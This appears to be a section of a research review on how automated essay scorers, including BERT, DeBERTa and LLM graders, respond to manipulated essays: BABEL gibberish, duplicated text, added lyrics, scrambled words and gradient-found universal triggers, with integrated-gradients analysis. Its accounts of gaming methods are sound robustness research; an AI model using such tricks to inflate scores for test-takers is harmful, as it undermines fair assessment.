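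The altered essays all passed through a program. If that step changed something the network relies on, most scores would move in the same direction whatever the alteration. ASAP essays contain capitalised placeholders for names and numbers, for example, and these appear in lower case in the published example of broken grammar. This explanation is only a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by running unaltered essays through the same program and checking whether their scores change. Kabra and colleagues describe no such control. They also tested no edits that ought to raise a score, such as correcting the grammar of a weak essay. If the network lowered those scores too, its scores would plainly not reflect quality.

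The best evidence that the network doesn't understand essays is that it gave gibberish 45% of the score range on average. If a real essay scored at half the range had song lyrics added and its score fell by the average amount, it would end up at about 23%, well below the average for gibberish.

### Scores for gibberish

BABEL takes three keywords and produces an essay of obscure words in grammatical-looking sentences, such as "Society will always foretell time". Perelman (2020) writes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that its purpose was to show that students could get a high score for incoherent prose by inserting the features that scoring engines use as proxies for good writing. Kabra and colleagues write that e-rater had consistently given BABEL essays a 5 or 6 out of 6.

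They took their keywords from the ASAP questions and report the average score on each question in points. The table subtracts the lowest possible score from each average and converts the result to a percentage of the score range, which should be zero in every case. For example, an average of 7.1 on a scale of 2 to 12 becomes (7.1 − 2)/10, or 51%.

| Scorer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Mean |
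|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIPFLOW | 40 | 20 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 40 | 37 | 34 |
| LSTM network | 51 | 30 | 57 | 37 | 55 | 30 | 46 | 57 | 45 |
| EASE | 80 | 68 | 67 | 67 | 75 | 30 | 64 | 72 | 65 |
| Memory network | 64 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 61 | 67 | 81 |
| BERT | 88 | 92 | 93 | 97 | 95 | 95 | 87 | 88 | 92 |

On average, the memory network and BERT gave these nonsense essays at least 60% of the score range on every question, and EASE did so on seven of the eight. Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the models did this, but SKIPFLOW and the LSTM network averaged below 60% on every question. They still gave the essays a third and nearly half of the available marks, respectively, and some individual scores were higher. On question 8, the LSTM network averaged 33.9 out of 60 but gave 53 to the one essay that the paper prints, while SKIPFLOW gave that essay 19.

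SKIPFLOW did best on gibberish but badly on broken grammar, synonyms and shuffling. The LSTM network, which did best when only part of an essay changed, came second.

The BERT result is the most striking in the table because the scorer comes from research on resisting manipulation. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* describes a system that computes three scores, for meaning, coherence and relevance to the question, and combines them with hand-picked features. Its training data can include a shuffled copy of every essay, an equal number of essays from other questions, or both.

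Kabra and colleagues describe this whole framework when they introduce their BERT scorer, but they don't specify which version they ran. If they used only the part that scores meaning, the 92% does not measure how well the defence works. If they ran the full system, the defence failed on a kind of text it had never trained on. That would not be very surprising, because BABEL's sentences are not a shuffled version of anything coherent, and its keywords come from the question, which may be enough to pass a relevance check. BERT in this system turns sentences into lists of numbers for other parts to use, so the result may not apply to a fine-tuned transformer scorer that reads the whole essay.

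In live testing, gibberish has to get past a filter as well as the scoring model. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) built a filter from a scoring engine's own features. It separated BABEL essays from real ones with 100% accuracy and flagged only 76 of 434,656 operational submissions. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) reports that BABEL essays are also easy to catch with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text lies from the training essays while allowing for how much those essays vary. Partly altered essays were harder to detect. When sentences from a speech were added, detection depended on how many the essay contained. Essays with only a few repeated sentences were too similar to the originals, so a filter that stops gibberish can still let a padded essay through to the scoring model.

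### Feature-based engines against deep models

Kabra and colleagues' scorers differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of model type, and EASE is only one feature-based engine. Susan Lottridge and colleagues at Cambium Assessment, an American testing company, made a more direct comparison in a 2020 conference paper by testing BERT scorers and a classical (feature-based) engine on the same set of gaming strategies. According to the summary in Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari's *Psychometric Considerations When Using Deep Learning for Automated Scoring* (2023), BERT was more susceptible than the classical engine to shuffled words, on-topic nonsense in complex language and off-topic essays, and gave all three higher scores than they deserved. It did better on duplicated essays.

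The summary gives these directions without sample sizes or score changes, so BERT's excess could be 0.1 points or 2 points. Even so, the result suggests that training on huge amounts of text does not necessarily make a model harder to fool. Deep models are as insensitive to meaning as the older engines for some changes to an essay but not for others.

BERT does worse on fluent nonsense in both the Cambium comparison and the gibberish table, with BERT at 92% of the score range and EASE at 65%. A plausible reason is that BERT learned English from formal published text, which BABEL's long words resemble more than a ninth-grader's words do. But the two networks with the lowest gibberish scores are also deep models, so not all deep models share the problem to the same degree.

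A classical engine can detect shuffled words without understanding the text, because shuffling disrupts the word sequences and grammar that its features measure. Shuffling whole sentences leaves most of those features intact. BERT takes word order as an input, and Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari thought that this might protect deep engines against some kinds of gaming, but the shuffled-word result contradicted this. Later studies of BERT's internals help explain why order has so little influence. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, have since tested DeBERTa, a newer model in the same family.

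Classical engines may handle off-topic essays better than neural models because many of them, including e-rater, compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question. An essay on another subject matches poorly. A BERT scorer trained only on on-topic essays has no examples from which to learn that topic matters.

The deep models look better than EASE on broken grammar. EASE raised the scores of 83% of the ungrammatical essays, while the average for all five scorers was 36%. If each scorer counts equally, the four deep ones averaged about 24%. Added sentences show no clear difference between EASE and the deep models, since none of the five distinguished relevant text from irrelevant text. The evidence on duplication is mixed. BERT handled it better than the classical engine in 2020, but Walsh and Ivan cite Ravindran and Choi's scorer as adding 0.93 points on a six-point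 scale when an essay appeared twice.

A model's agreement with human raters does not predict most of these results. On the ASAP essays, Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari list an average QWK of 0.70 for EASE and 0.76 for both a version of the LSTM network and a BERT scorer from another team. Yet the LSTM network and Kabra and colleagues' BERT scorer differ by 47 percentage points on gibberish.

Most BERT models accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which complicates tests on long essays. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari count 587 of the 723 essays on question 8 as longer than that, along with 692 of 1,783 on question 1. If a scorer cuts off the excess, lyrics added at the end of a long essay never reach the model, so an unchanged score doesn't show how the model responds to lyrics. Lyrics added at the start would push the student's own ending past the limit. Some scorers avoid this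 by splitting the essay into overlapping parts, but they lose the connections between the parts. A tester therefore needs to know how a scorer handles long essays before interpreting how the position of added text affects the score.

Some operational systems now combine classical features with deep models. In one western US state, a classical engine scored 12 writing questions in one test administration, and a hybrid of classical features and BERT scored them in another. The hybrid had higher QWK with human raters on all three traits: 0.64 against 0.57 for conventions, 0.60 against 0.54 for evidence and 0.63 against 0.59 for organisation. The two engines scored different students' answers, so part of the gain may come from differences in the answers. In principle, a hybrid could also be harder to game because classical features could catch shuffled words and BERT could catch duplication,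 but the chapter reports no manipulation tests of a hybrid. It advises that deep engines still need the same kinds of filters as classical engines.

### Replacing whole answers in a 2026 test

Walsh and Ivan's situational judgement scorer is a newer kind of hybrid, in which a language model from the GPT-5 family checks answers for signs of a skill such as collaboration and a regression converts them into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers chose a sample of 545 answers to 30 questions to cover the score range evenly.

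In one replacement experiment, the scorer received each student's answer paired with the wrong question. This is a good off-topic test because the writing is real and coherent, and only its fit to the question has changed.

| Answer scored under | Mean score | Share with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own question | 3.11 | 3.7% |
| Another question on the same skill | 2.38 | 13.2% |
| A question on a different skill | 1.69 | 35.0% |

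Walsh and Ivan consider the off-topic answers appropriately penalised. The penalty is large when the answer comes from a question on a different skill, which shows that the scorer applies different criteria to different questions. But if an answer to another question deserves no credit, 65% of these answers scored too high, as did 87% of those from questions on the same skill. On these averages, a student who memorised a decent answer about collaboration and used it for every collaboration question would lose about 0.7 points. Walsh and Ivan suggest a separate flag for off-topic answers.

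Appending one generic sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the mean score from 3.11 to 3.28. The standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. The sentence expresses a quality the test assesses, so a human rater might reward it too, but neither it nor the borrowed answer addresses the scenario the student was given.

Rewording the answers affected scores less. The researchers had a language model rewrite them at different reading levels while keeping their meaning. Versions at about a third-grade level scored 2.89 on average, and versions at about a first-year college level scored 3.22. The simplest versions were also shorter, at 42 words against 54 in the originals, so they may have lost some content. One answer about the two quarrelling friends scored 4.6 both in its original form and when rewritten at a second-grade level.

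The scorer did give lower scores once the text became unreadable. The mean score fell to 2.24 with random errors in 40% of the characters and to 1.70 with errors in half of them. The latter is almost exactly what a coherent answer scored when paired with a question about a different skill.

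## Correlation and duplication studies of essay length

Adding song lyrics to an essay changes both its content and its length, so a higher score could reflect either. Researchers have studied length by itself for more than twenty years, but discussions often conflate three claims that need different evidence.

Studies of essay length test three claims. The first is that human raters give longer essays higher marks. A correlation between word counts and human scores is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show that the raters are wrong, because students with more to say usually write more. The second is that automated scores correlate with length more strongly than human scores do. Testing this requires human and machine scores for the same essays, and an allowance for random error in both. The third is that adding text without adding content, such as a second copy of the essay, raises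 the score. This needs an experiment, because students rarely hand in the same essay with and without padding.

### How much human raters reward length

Essay length correlates strongly with human scores. In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) report an average correlation of 0.70 over the eight ASAP questions and 0.59 for essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). A correlation of 0.70 means that length predicts about half of the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49). Perelman reports a similar share, 40% to 60%, for 25-minute essays, and finds that the link weakens considerably when students have more time.

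In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) examined whether raters are right to reward length, using 2,389 TOEFL essays by secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. English proficiency and background variables such as gender explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. Some of the extra 24 percentage points may reflect writing skill rather than a reward for length itself, because the proficiency measure included no second writing sample. It combined grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinions of their own writing.

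The same team then gave 84 trainee teachers a set of essays in which the short, medium and long ones had the same mix of expert scores. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70 on a scale of 0 to 5. The gap was wider among the weakest essays, where the averages were 2.33 and 1.49. The trainees may have marked long essays too harshly, or the experts may have overvalued length. In the second case, a long essay that the experts scored 2 really is worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees were right. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters, but their experiment can't rule this out because its only measure of quality is the experts' scores.

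### Scorers that learn from human scores

A scorer trained on human scores will tend to learn whatever reward for length they contain. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) compared two versions of e-rater on TOEFL essays. The early one, e-rater99, explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length predicted. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a finding that word count and its square alone explain 53% of the variation in human scores.

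They also cite results from a US national writing assessment in which standard e-rater models weighted length more heavily than the raters did. Simple correlations can exaggerate such a difference, because random error in human scores lowers their correlation with length, and a statistical model averages much of that error away. Suppose length correlates at 0.70 with human scores that have a reliability of 0.77. Scores free of random error would correlate with length at 0.70/√0.77, or about 0.80. A model whose scores correlated with length at 0.80 might therefore just be applying the raters' own standard more consistently.

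*Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) provides better evidence that feature weighting affects how strongly scores correlate with essay length. A version of e-rater that weighted all features equally was just as reliable, but its scores correlated significantly less with length. Developers can therefore remove part of e-rater's dependence on length by changing the weights, without losing reliability.

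Neural networks have no explicit feature for length, but Jeon and Strube showed that length can easily affect them. Taghipour and Ng's network averages its internal states over the words of the essay, which removes most of the direct effect of length. Jeon and Strube built a simple network of this type but divided the sum of the states by the average length of all essays on the question instead of the essay's own length. If that average is 400 words, a 200-word essay gets half the values that ordinary averaging would give it, and an 800-word essay gets double.

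This one change raised the average QWK on ASAP from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as more elaborate networks (0.764). On the TOEFL essays, where length predicts scores less well, accuracy stayed at about 64%. Jeon and Strube conclude that the success of earlier networks on ASAP might also be partly due to length.

Their results for individual questions weaken the case. On question 8, QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706, about 70% of the total gain. The average gain over the other seven questions was only about 0.01. Question 8 is also where they found a rather low correlation between length and scores, so that correlation is unlikely to explain the improvement. The change made almost no difference to a version built on XLNet, a pretrained language model, though such a model may already represent length another way.

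Jeon and Strube's remedy gives the network more information about content. They divide the scored essays into low, middle and high groups and measure how far a new essay's word frequencies are from those of each group, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The network receives these three numbers along with its own summary of the essay.

| Version | ASAP, QWK before | ASAP, QWK after | TOEFL, accuracy before | TOEFL, accuracy after |
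|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.766 | 0.772 | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| XLNet | 0.767 | 0.786 | 71.8% | 72.8% |

Agreement improved in every case, but better agreement doesn't show that a scorer relies less on length, and Jeon and Strube did not test padded essays. The design probably gives only partial protection against padding. Pasting an essay in twice leaves its relative word frequencies unchanged, so the three new numbers would stay the same. But the improved network still divides by the average length, so the rest of its input would roughly double.

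### Adding length without content

Kabra and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of length by inserting text both with and without making the essay longer. Insertions at the start and end were more likely to raise the score when they lengthened the essay, but the increase was hardly any larger. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes scores for these insertions as proportional to length.

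Length may not account for all of the additional rises. To insert text and keep the length constant, the program must have removed or overwritten some of the student's own writing. The longer version therefore contained more of the student's work, which may deserve credit.

Copying the entire essay avoids this problem because it keeps everything the student wrote. Ravindran and Choi, both at ETS, fine-tuned a DeBERTa scorer on 15,528 essays from PERSUADE 2.0 and tested it on another 10,356. Its QWK with human raters was 0.87. They then altered every test essay and recorded how the score changed on the 1-to-6 scale. The numbered columns group the essays by their original human score.

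| Alteration | All essays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay appears twice | +0.93 | +0.82 | +0.91 | +0.99 | +1.04 | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Essay appears three times | +1.28 | +1.12 | +1.42 | +1.49 | +1.33 | +0.71 | +0.01 |
| Words scrambled | −2.10 | −0.39 | −1.08 | −1.86 | −2.69 | −3.59 | −4.29 |

After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point, and about 10% gained two. With three copies, half gained one point and 40% gained two. Very few essays lost points, so a student would risk little by trying this unless someone noticed. People in the Kabra survey, by contrast, mostly lowered the score when an essay repeated even some of its sentences.

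The gains were largest in the middle of the scale, where one point often decides whether a student counts as proficient. Ravindran and Choi attribute this to the model's use of length as a proxy for quality in borderline cases. Strong essays also have less room to gain before they reach the maximum score, but this doesn't explain why essays scored 5 or 6 gained less from three copies than from two. Strong essays tend to be long already, so three copies may be much longer than anything in the training set, and the model couldn't have learned how length relates to score at those lengths. Truncation is an unlikely cause, since DeBERTa can process far more text than three copies of the longest essay.

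Adding text raised this scorer's marks only if the words were in a readable order. Scrambling the words, which doesn't change an essay's length, cut the average score by 2.10 points and took the best essays almost to the bottom of the scale.

A second scrambling test lowered scores by just 0.06. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the model may be largely insensitive to sentence order. But their program reordered the blocks of text separated by line breaks, which are often whole paragraphs, and it would not have changed an essay with no line breaks. Moving intact paragraphs damages an essay much less than shuffling its sentences, so a small penalty may be partly justified.

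Adding sophisticated vocabulary did not raise scores. Ravindran and Choi appended ten words chosen at random from the 100 most typical of high-scoring essays, which lowered scores by 0.09 on average. Ten words typical of low-scoring essays, mostly misspellings, lowered them by 0.13. A short passage of abstract, impressive-sounding sentences that would fit any topic lowered them by 0.05. Ravindran and Choi think the model may detect that the additions don't match the topic. The additions may also have been too short to matter, since ten mostly misspelled words lowered scores only slightly more than ten sophisticated ones. They tested only one passage and one number of words.

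A simple program can detect exact copies, as Ravindran and Choi acknowledge, and e-rater already flags repetition. A student who restated each paragraph in new words would probably avoid detection, and the experiment doesn't show how much that kind of padding would raise the score.

They also tested only one model and call the study preliminary. Other transformer scorers may behave differently. Cambium's BERT scorers handled duplicated essays better than its classical engine did, and Walsh and Ivan's LLM-based scorer gave duplicated answers lower scores.

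### Length and LLM graders

An LLM grader that works only from a rubric has not been trained on human essay scores, so it has less opportunity to learn human raters' tendency to reward length. Early results were consistent with this. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), human scores correlated strongly with length, while Llama's scores mostly correlated moderately (0.42 to 0.66) and ChatGPT's hardly correlated at all (0 to 0.20).

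*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human scores with those of Llama-3.1-70B on three data sets, including DREsS and ELLIPSE, which contain essays by people learning English.

| Data set | Human scores and length | Model scores and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

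Kucia and colleagues take the lower correlation on ASAP 2.0 to mean that the model is less sensitive to length than the raters and follows the rubric's content criteria more strictly. Random error could produce the same figure. If the model's scores were the human scores plus random error, their correlation with length would equal their correlation with the human scores multiplied by 0.71, the human scores' own correlation with length. The published agreement figures imply that the model's scores correlate with the raters' at about 0.61, so the expected correlation with length is 0.61 × 0.71, or 0.43. The observed 0.47 is slightly higher, so it does not indicate any special resistance to length.

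On ELLIPSE, by contrast, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length (0.33) than the raters' scores did (0.18). Correlations can't show whether length itself influenced the model or something that accompanies length did, such as fuller development, which the ELLIPSE raters were not directly scoring.

Another test for length bias is whether the machine's errors change as essays get longer. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, using four small open models and 1,199 ASAP essays. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and scoring method, the machine's score fell relative to the human score as length increased. They describe this as the opposite of the verbosity bias others have found in large models that judge text.

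But this pattern also arises when a grader's scores vary too little. Suppose a grader gives every essay a 3, while people give short essays a 2 and long ones a 4. The grader overrates the short essays and underrates the long ones by one point, although length has no effect on its scores. Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they scored separate traits and stretched the results to fill the scale, the trend largely disappeared for the better-calibrated models.

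A baseline that scored essays by length alone reached a QWK of 0.523, while the best of the small models reached 0.388. Choosing an LLM grader by its QWK on ASAP may therefore partly select for sensitivity to length.

### A correlation that disappears across writers

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) studied length in exam answers written by language models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, in most cases against an official answer or a detailed rubric. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. Each grader's median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74, which looks like a strong preference for length.

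Between the two writers, however, longer answers scored only slightly higher. Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, yet their average scores were 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a grader awards one point for each correct idea and ignores length. A concise writer needs 40 characters per idea and a wordy writer needs 90. Each writes three answers to the same question.

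| Correct ideas, and so points | Concise writer's length | Wordy writer's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 |
| 3 | 120 | 270 |
| Average: 2 | Average: 80 | Average: 180 |

Over all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72. It comes entirely from the number of ideas, because answers with more ideas tend to be longer. The two writers have the same average score, although one writes more than twice as much. Lin explains the exam results in the same way and treats them as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a pattern found within them.

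Some of Lin's data don't fit the example. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed near 230 characters. If better answers are longer because they cover more, Luna's answers should have become longer too.

Nearly equal average scores do not rule out a reward for length either. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the graders favoured long answers, the two effects could cancel out. No human marked the answers, so their true quality is unknown. Lin's comparison shows that a within-question correlation is poor evidence of length bias, but showing that the graders have no such bias would require an experiment that padded the same answers.

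### Where length is still a dominant signal

Among current types of scorer, the fine-tuned transformer has the clearest problem. Ravindran and Choi's model agreed closely with human raters but still gave most students an extra point when their essay was repeated in full. The model probably didn't learn to separate length from development because long essays in the training set usually deserved their higher scores and students rarely submit an essay repeated in full. A generative model fine-tuned on scored essays could also learn to reward length in this way.

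Essay length dominated scoring in e-rater99, a feature-based engine, and mattered less in later versions. The evidence that networks trained from scratch rely on length is weaker, and consists mainly of their agreement with ASAP scores and the modest effect Kabra and colleagues found when essays were lengthened.

LLM graders that work from a rubric have so far not shown a comparable dependence on length. Their scores often correlate with length, as human scores do, and on ELLIPSE the correlation is stronger than it is for human scores. But none of these correlational studies shows that length without added content raises their scores, and in the one duplication result above, duplication lowered them.

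## Studies of what drives the score inside the model

Repeating an essay's text and comparing the scores shows that a scorer reacts, but not which words or internal signals caused the reaction. In work posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, Singla and colleagues looked for the words that drove the scores from SKIPFLOW, a memory network, and their own BERT scorer. They used about 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP questions and relied mainly on integrated gradients, which divides a model's output among the parts of its input.

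### How integrated gradients divide a score among words

A neural scorer represents words as lists of numbers, so a program can change those numbers gradually from a blank input to the essay's actual values and record how much each word adds to the score along the way.

The fade starts at a baseline, an input that stands for "no essay". Singla and colleagues set every number to zero, because an empty essay should score 0. The path from the baseline to the essay is a straight line, so 30% of the way along, every number has 30% of its final value. At each point the program computes a gradient for each number, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that number increased slightly and the others stayed the same. It averages this rate over the whole path and multiplies the average by the distance the number has travelled:

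$$IG_i(x,b) = (x_i - b_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the scorer, $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the essay, $b_i$ is its baseline value and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. A word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the numbers that represent it.

A toy grader for the answer "attract insects" could represent each word by a number, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. If $a$ stands for "attract", $s$ stands for "insects", and the score is $2s + as$, then "insects" alone earns 2 points, "attract" alone earns none, and the two together earn 3.

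| Point on the path | Gradient for "insects" ($2 + a$) | Gradient for "attract" ($s$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start, both 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Halfway, both 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| End, both 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average, and so contribution | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 3, the full score, and each word gets half of the one-point bonus for the two appearing together. Using only the gradients at the end of the path would give 3 and 1, which add up to 4 because they count the bonus twice.

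The contributions always add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, the essay's score minus the baseline's, because the path covers the whole change in the score. Each tiny step along the path changes every number a little, and the score changes by the sum of each number's gradient times the change in that number.

The contributions therefore equal the score only if the model gives the baseline a zero. A rubric may require a zero, but a trained network may not give one. In an appendix, Singla and colleagues report that removing every word from responses to question 7, scored from 0 to 30, lowered BERT's scores by about half the range but the memory network's by only 20%, or 6 points. An essay that the memory network scored 16 would still get about 10 points with no words in it. Word contributions explain only part of such a score, which makes the network's small reactions to other changes less surprising.

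### Deleting the words that matter least

In an example essay about library censorship, the three models' scores depended on largely different parts of the input. SKIPFLOW gave no weight to anything after roughly the first 30% of the text. In the memory network, words throughout the essay contributed to the score, but words like "to" and "of" contributed more than "shelves" or "libraries". In BERT, most of the contribution came from the markers that the model adds around the student's text.

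Singla and colleagues then deleted words, starting with those that contributed least. With a quarter of the words gone, BERT's agreement with human raters (QWK) was at least 95% of its original value. The other two scorers tolerated more deletion. They conclude that the models' scores depend on only 30 to 50% of the words.

However, agreement can stay stable when scores fall, because a small drop in nearly every score barely changes QWK. On question 7, cutting 20% of the words lowered 88% of BERT's scores, but only by an average of 5% of the range, or 1.5 points out of 30.

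The deletion test also favours a finding of stability, because it removes the words that the models use least. Singla and colleagues report that cutting 40% of the words this way changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%, whereas Kabra and colleagues' deletions had lowered them by about 20%. Kabra and colleagues removed whole sentences, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which words were removed. People can often follow a text without its small words too, as in a newspaper headline, but they would still take marks off an essay written that way.

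### Do the models treat an essay as a bag of words?

A bag-of-words model records which words an essay contains and ignores their order. The toy grader above is one, since it would also give "insects attract" 3 points. Singla and colleagues conclude that all three neural scorers behave essentially like bag-of-words models, although they take whole sequences of words as input.

The main evidence comes from shuffling the texts. Putting the sentences in random order changed scores by 10% for SKIPFLOW, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT, and almost half of the changes were increases. Each word's contribution to the score barely changed, and shuffling individual words gave similar results. In one example, the researchers kept only the 40% of words that contributed most and scrambled them. The scores out of 30 went from 25 to 26 with SKIPFLOW, from 16 to 15 with the memory network and from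 4 to 5 with BERT. Two language-testing experts had wanted lower scores for the shuffled texts.

Replacing words with similar ones also had little effect. The team ranked each essay's words by their contribution to the score, then replaced the top and bottom tenth with their nearest neighbours in a standard set of word representations. A neighbour can change the meaning, as when "cleverness" replaces "agility" in a sentence about exercise. Scores changed by 9.8% for SKIPFLOW, 2.4% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. The models apparently depend more on the general kind of word than on the exact word.

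The bag-of-words description fits BERT best. A true bag-of-words model would give a shuffled essay the same score, but SKIPFLOW's 10% change would be half a point on a scale of 1 to 6 if the figure refers to the score range. SKIPFLOW responds to word order, but its response has little to do with quality, since shuffling raised the scores of so many essays. The memory network's 2% change is weak evidence that it ignores word order, because its scores depend so little on the text. That network also doesn't give each word a fixed value, since the same word could raise the score of one essay and lower the score of another.

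In a 2025 test, scrambling the words lowered the scores from Ravindran and Choi's DeBERTa scorer by 2.10 points on a scale of 1 to 6, or 42% of the range. A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so its scores would not have changed. Singla and colleagues' description therefore doesn't hold for transformer scorers in general.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer averaged or otherwise pooled BERT's output and passed it through one small layer. They also tried fine-tuning BERT itself and report no significant difference in results, but don't give separate shuffling figures for that version. ASAP has at most about 1,800 essays per question, while DeBERTa was trained on 15,528. A larger training set gives a model more chance to learn that garbled sentences go with low scores. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor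 at a time.

### False facts and showy vocabulary

Singla and colleagues also looked at the false statements from Kabra and colleagues' toolkit. When an essay about patience opened with the claim that the world is flat, the false sentence contributed positively to the models' scoring. SKIPFLOW's score rose from 24 to 25 out of 30, BERT's rose from 21 to 22, and the memory network's stayed at 18. A one-point rise on a single essay is weak evidence that false statements generally raise scores, but it does show that a false sentence can earn credit, as expected from a model that has learned which words go with good marks and cannot check facts.

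The vocabulary result is more surprising, because Perelman designed BABEL's obscure prose to win high scores. Singla and colleagues found that rare words in BABEL essays, such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity", lowered the score, while more familiar words, such as "celebration" and "demonstration", raised it. They conclude that their results don't support the claim that complex vocabulary earns higher scores.

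That conclusion applies to their three neural scorers. Perelman's evidence concerned e-rater, which measures vocabulary directly, so both findings can be right. DeBERTa's scores also fell slightly when Ravindran and Choi added ten sophisticated words.

Gibberish may still score well despite the negative contributions. Kabra and colleagues' BERT scorer gave BABEL essays 92% of the score range on average. If the newer BERT scorer behaves similarly, its high scores must come from the ordinary words, the markers around the text or the baseline, because the rare words only lower the score.

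### Universal triggers

The tests so far mostly concern overstability. To look for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for universal triggers. Starting with a short placeholder string of words, a program uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would move the scores of a batch of essays furthest in the desired direction. It makes the most promising replacements and repeats the process. Finding a trigger this way requires access to the model's internals, but using one doesn't, so any test-taker could use a leaked trigger to cheat.

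The paper reports that triggers of three or five words fool the models more than 95% of the time, but its table of results for five questions shows lower rates. Each range below gives the percentage of essays whose scores rose, across the three scorers.

| Trigger length | Question 1 | Question 4 | Question 6 | Question 7 | Question 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 67–71 | 89–100 | 66–86 | 55–60 | 41–46 |
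| 5 words | 73–79 | 90–100 | 73–97 | 58–65 | 43–49 |
| 10 words | 79–85 | 91–100 | 87–100 | 68–78 | 55–59 |
| 20 words | 83–93 | 94–100 | 95–100 | 84–90 | 61–71 |

With triggers of three or five words, only four of the 30 combinations of scorer, question and length exceed 95%, and none of the four involves BERT. The claim may rest partly on questions outside the table, such as question 5, where one three-word trigger raised every SKIPFLOW score, by an average of half the score range.

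Averaged over the whole table, triggers designed to raise scores succeeded with 78% of essays, and those designed to lower them succeeded with 57%. But scores on questions 7 and 8, the two narrative tasks, were easier to lower than to raise, and three-word triggers lowered 61 to 81% of them. Question 8's scores were the hardest to raise, which may be partly because a few words make up a smaller share of a long essay. Length can't be the whole explanation, because question 7's essays are shorter than question 1's and their scores were still harder to raise.

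The success rates count any rise in score, however small. Three random words would also raise some scores, and the paper gives no results for random words. The rate of 41 to 46% on question 8 may therefore be little or no higher than random words would produce. The large average shifts are better evidence of oversensitivity. Some triggers also worked on questions other than the one used to find them. In the best case, three-word triggers from one question raised 95% of scores on another, again by about half the score range.

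Singla and colleagues trace the triggers to accidental patterns in the training essays. Many trigger words are archaic, rare or foreign, and some occur mostly in essays with one score. On question 4, for instance, a misspelling of "conclusion" is associated with a score of 0. They measure such links with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio of how often a word and a score occur together to how often they would do so by chance. A value of zero means no link. The 12 examples in the paper range from 0.75 to 3.28.

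Those values support the explanation less than they seem to. A word that appears in only one training essay occurs with only one score, so almost any rare word will have a high value with some score. To show that this link makes triggers effective, one would have to compare them with equally rare words that don't work as triggers. The text also describes the most harmful triggers as having the lowest values, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

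Trigger words contributed about three times as much to the score as ordinary words, and the team later used this pattern to build a detector. Together with the BABEL result, this suggests that rarity alone doesn't raise a score. A rare word may help if it appeared in high-scoring training essays but may not if it was absent from the training data.

### What trait scorers have in common

Integrated gradients assign credit to words, but rubrics describe qualities such as organisation. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, tried to connect the two by studying activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its score. They used four fine-tuned Longformers, transformers built for long texts, to score organisation, main idea, support and language. The team balanced the training essays to weaken the link between length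 and score, and the models' agreement with human raters ranged from 0.78 to 0.84.

They compressed thousands of activations per essay into at most 125 statistically independent components. They did the same for features that people can interpret, such as sentence counts, word lists and discourse relations (for example, whether one passage gives evidence for another or contrasts with it). Then they looked for components that rose and fell with groups of features.

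| Type of feature | Organisation | Language | Support | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse relations | 41% | 30% | 36% | 23% |
| Word lists | 13% | 26% | 19% | 21% |
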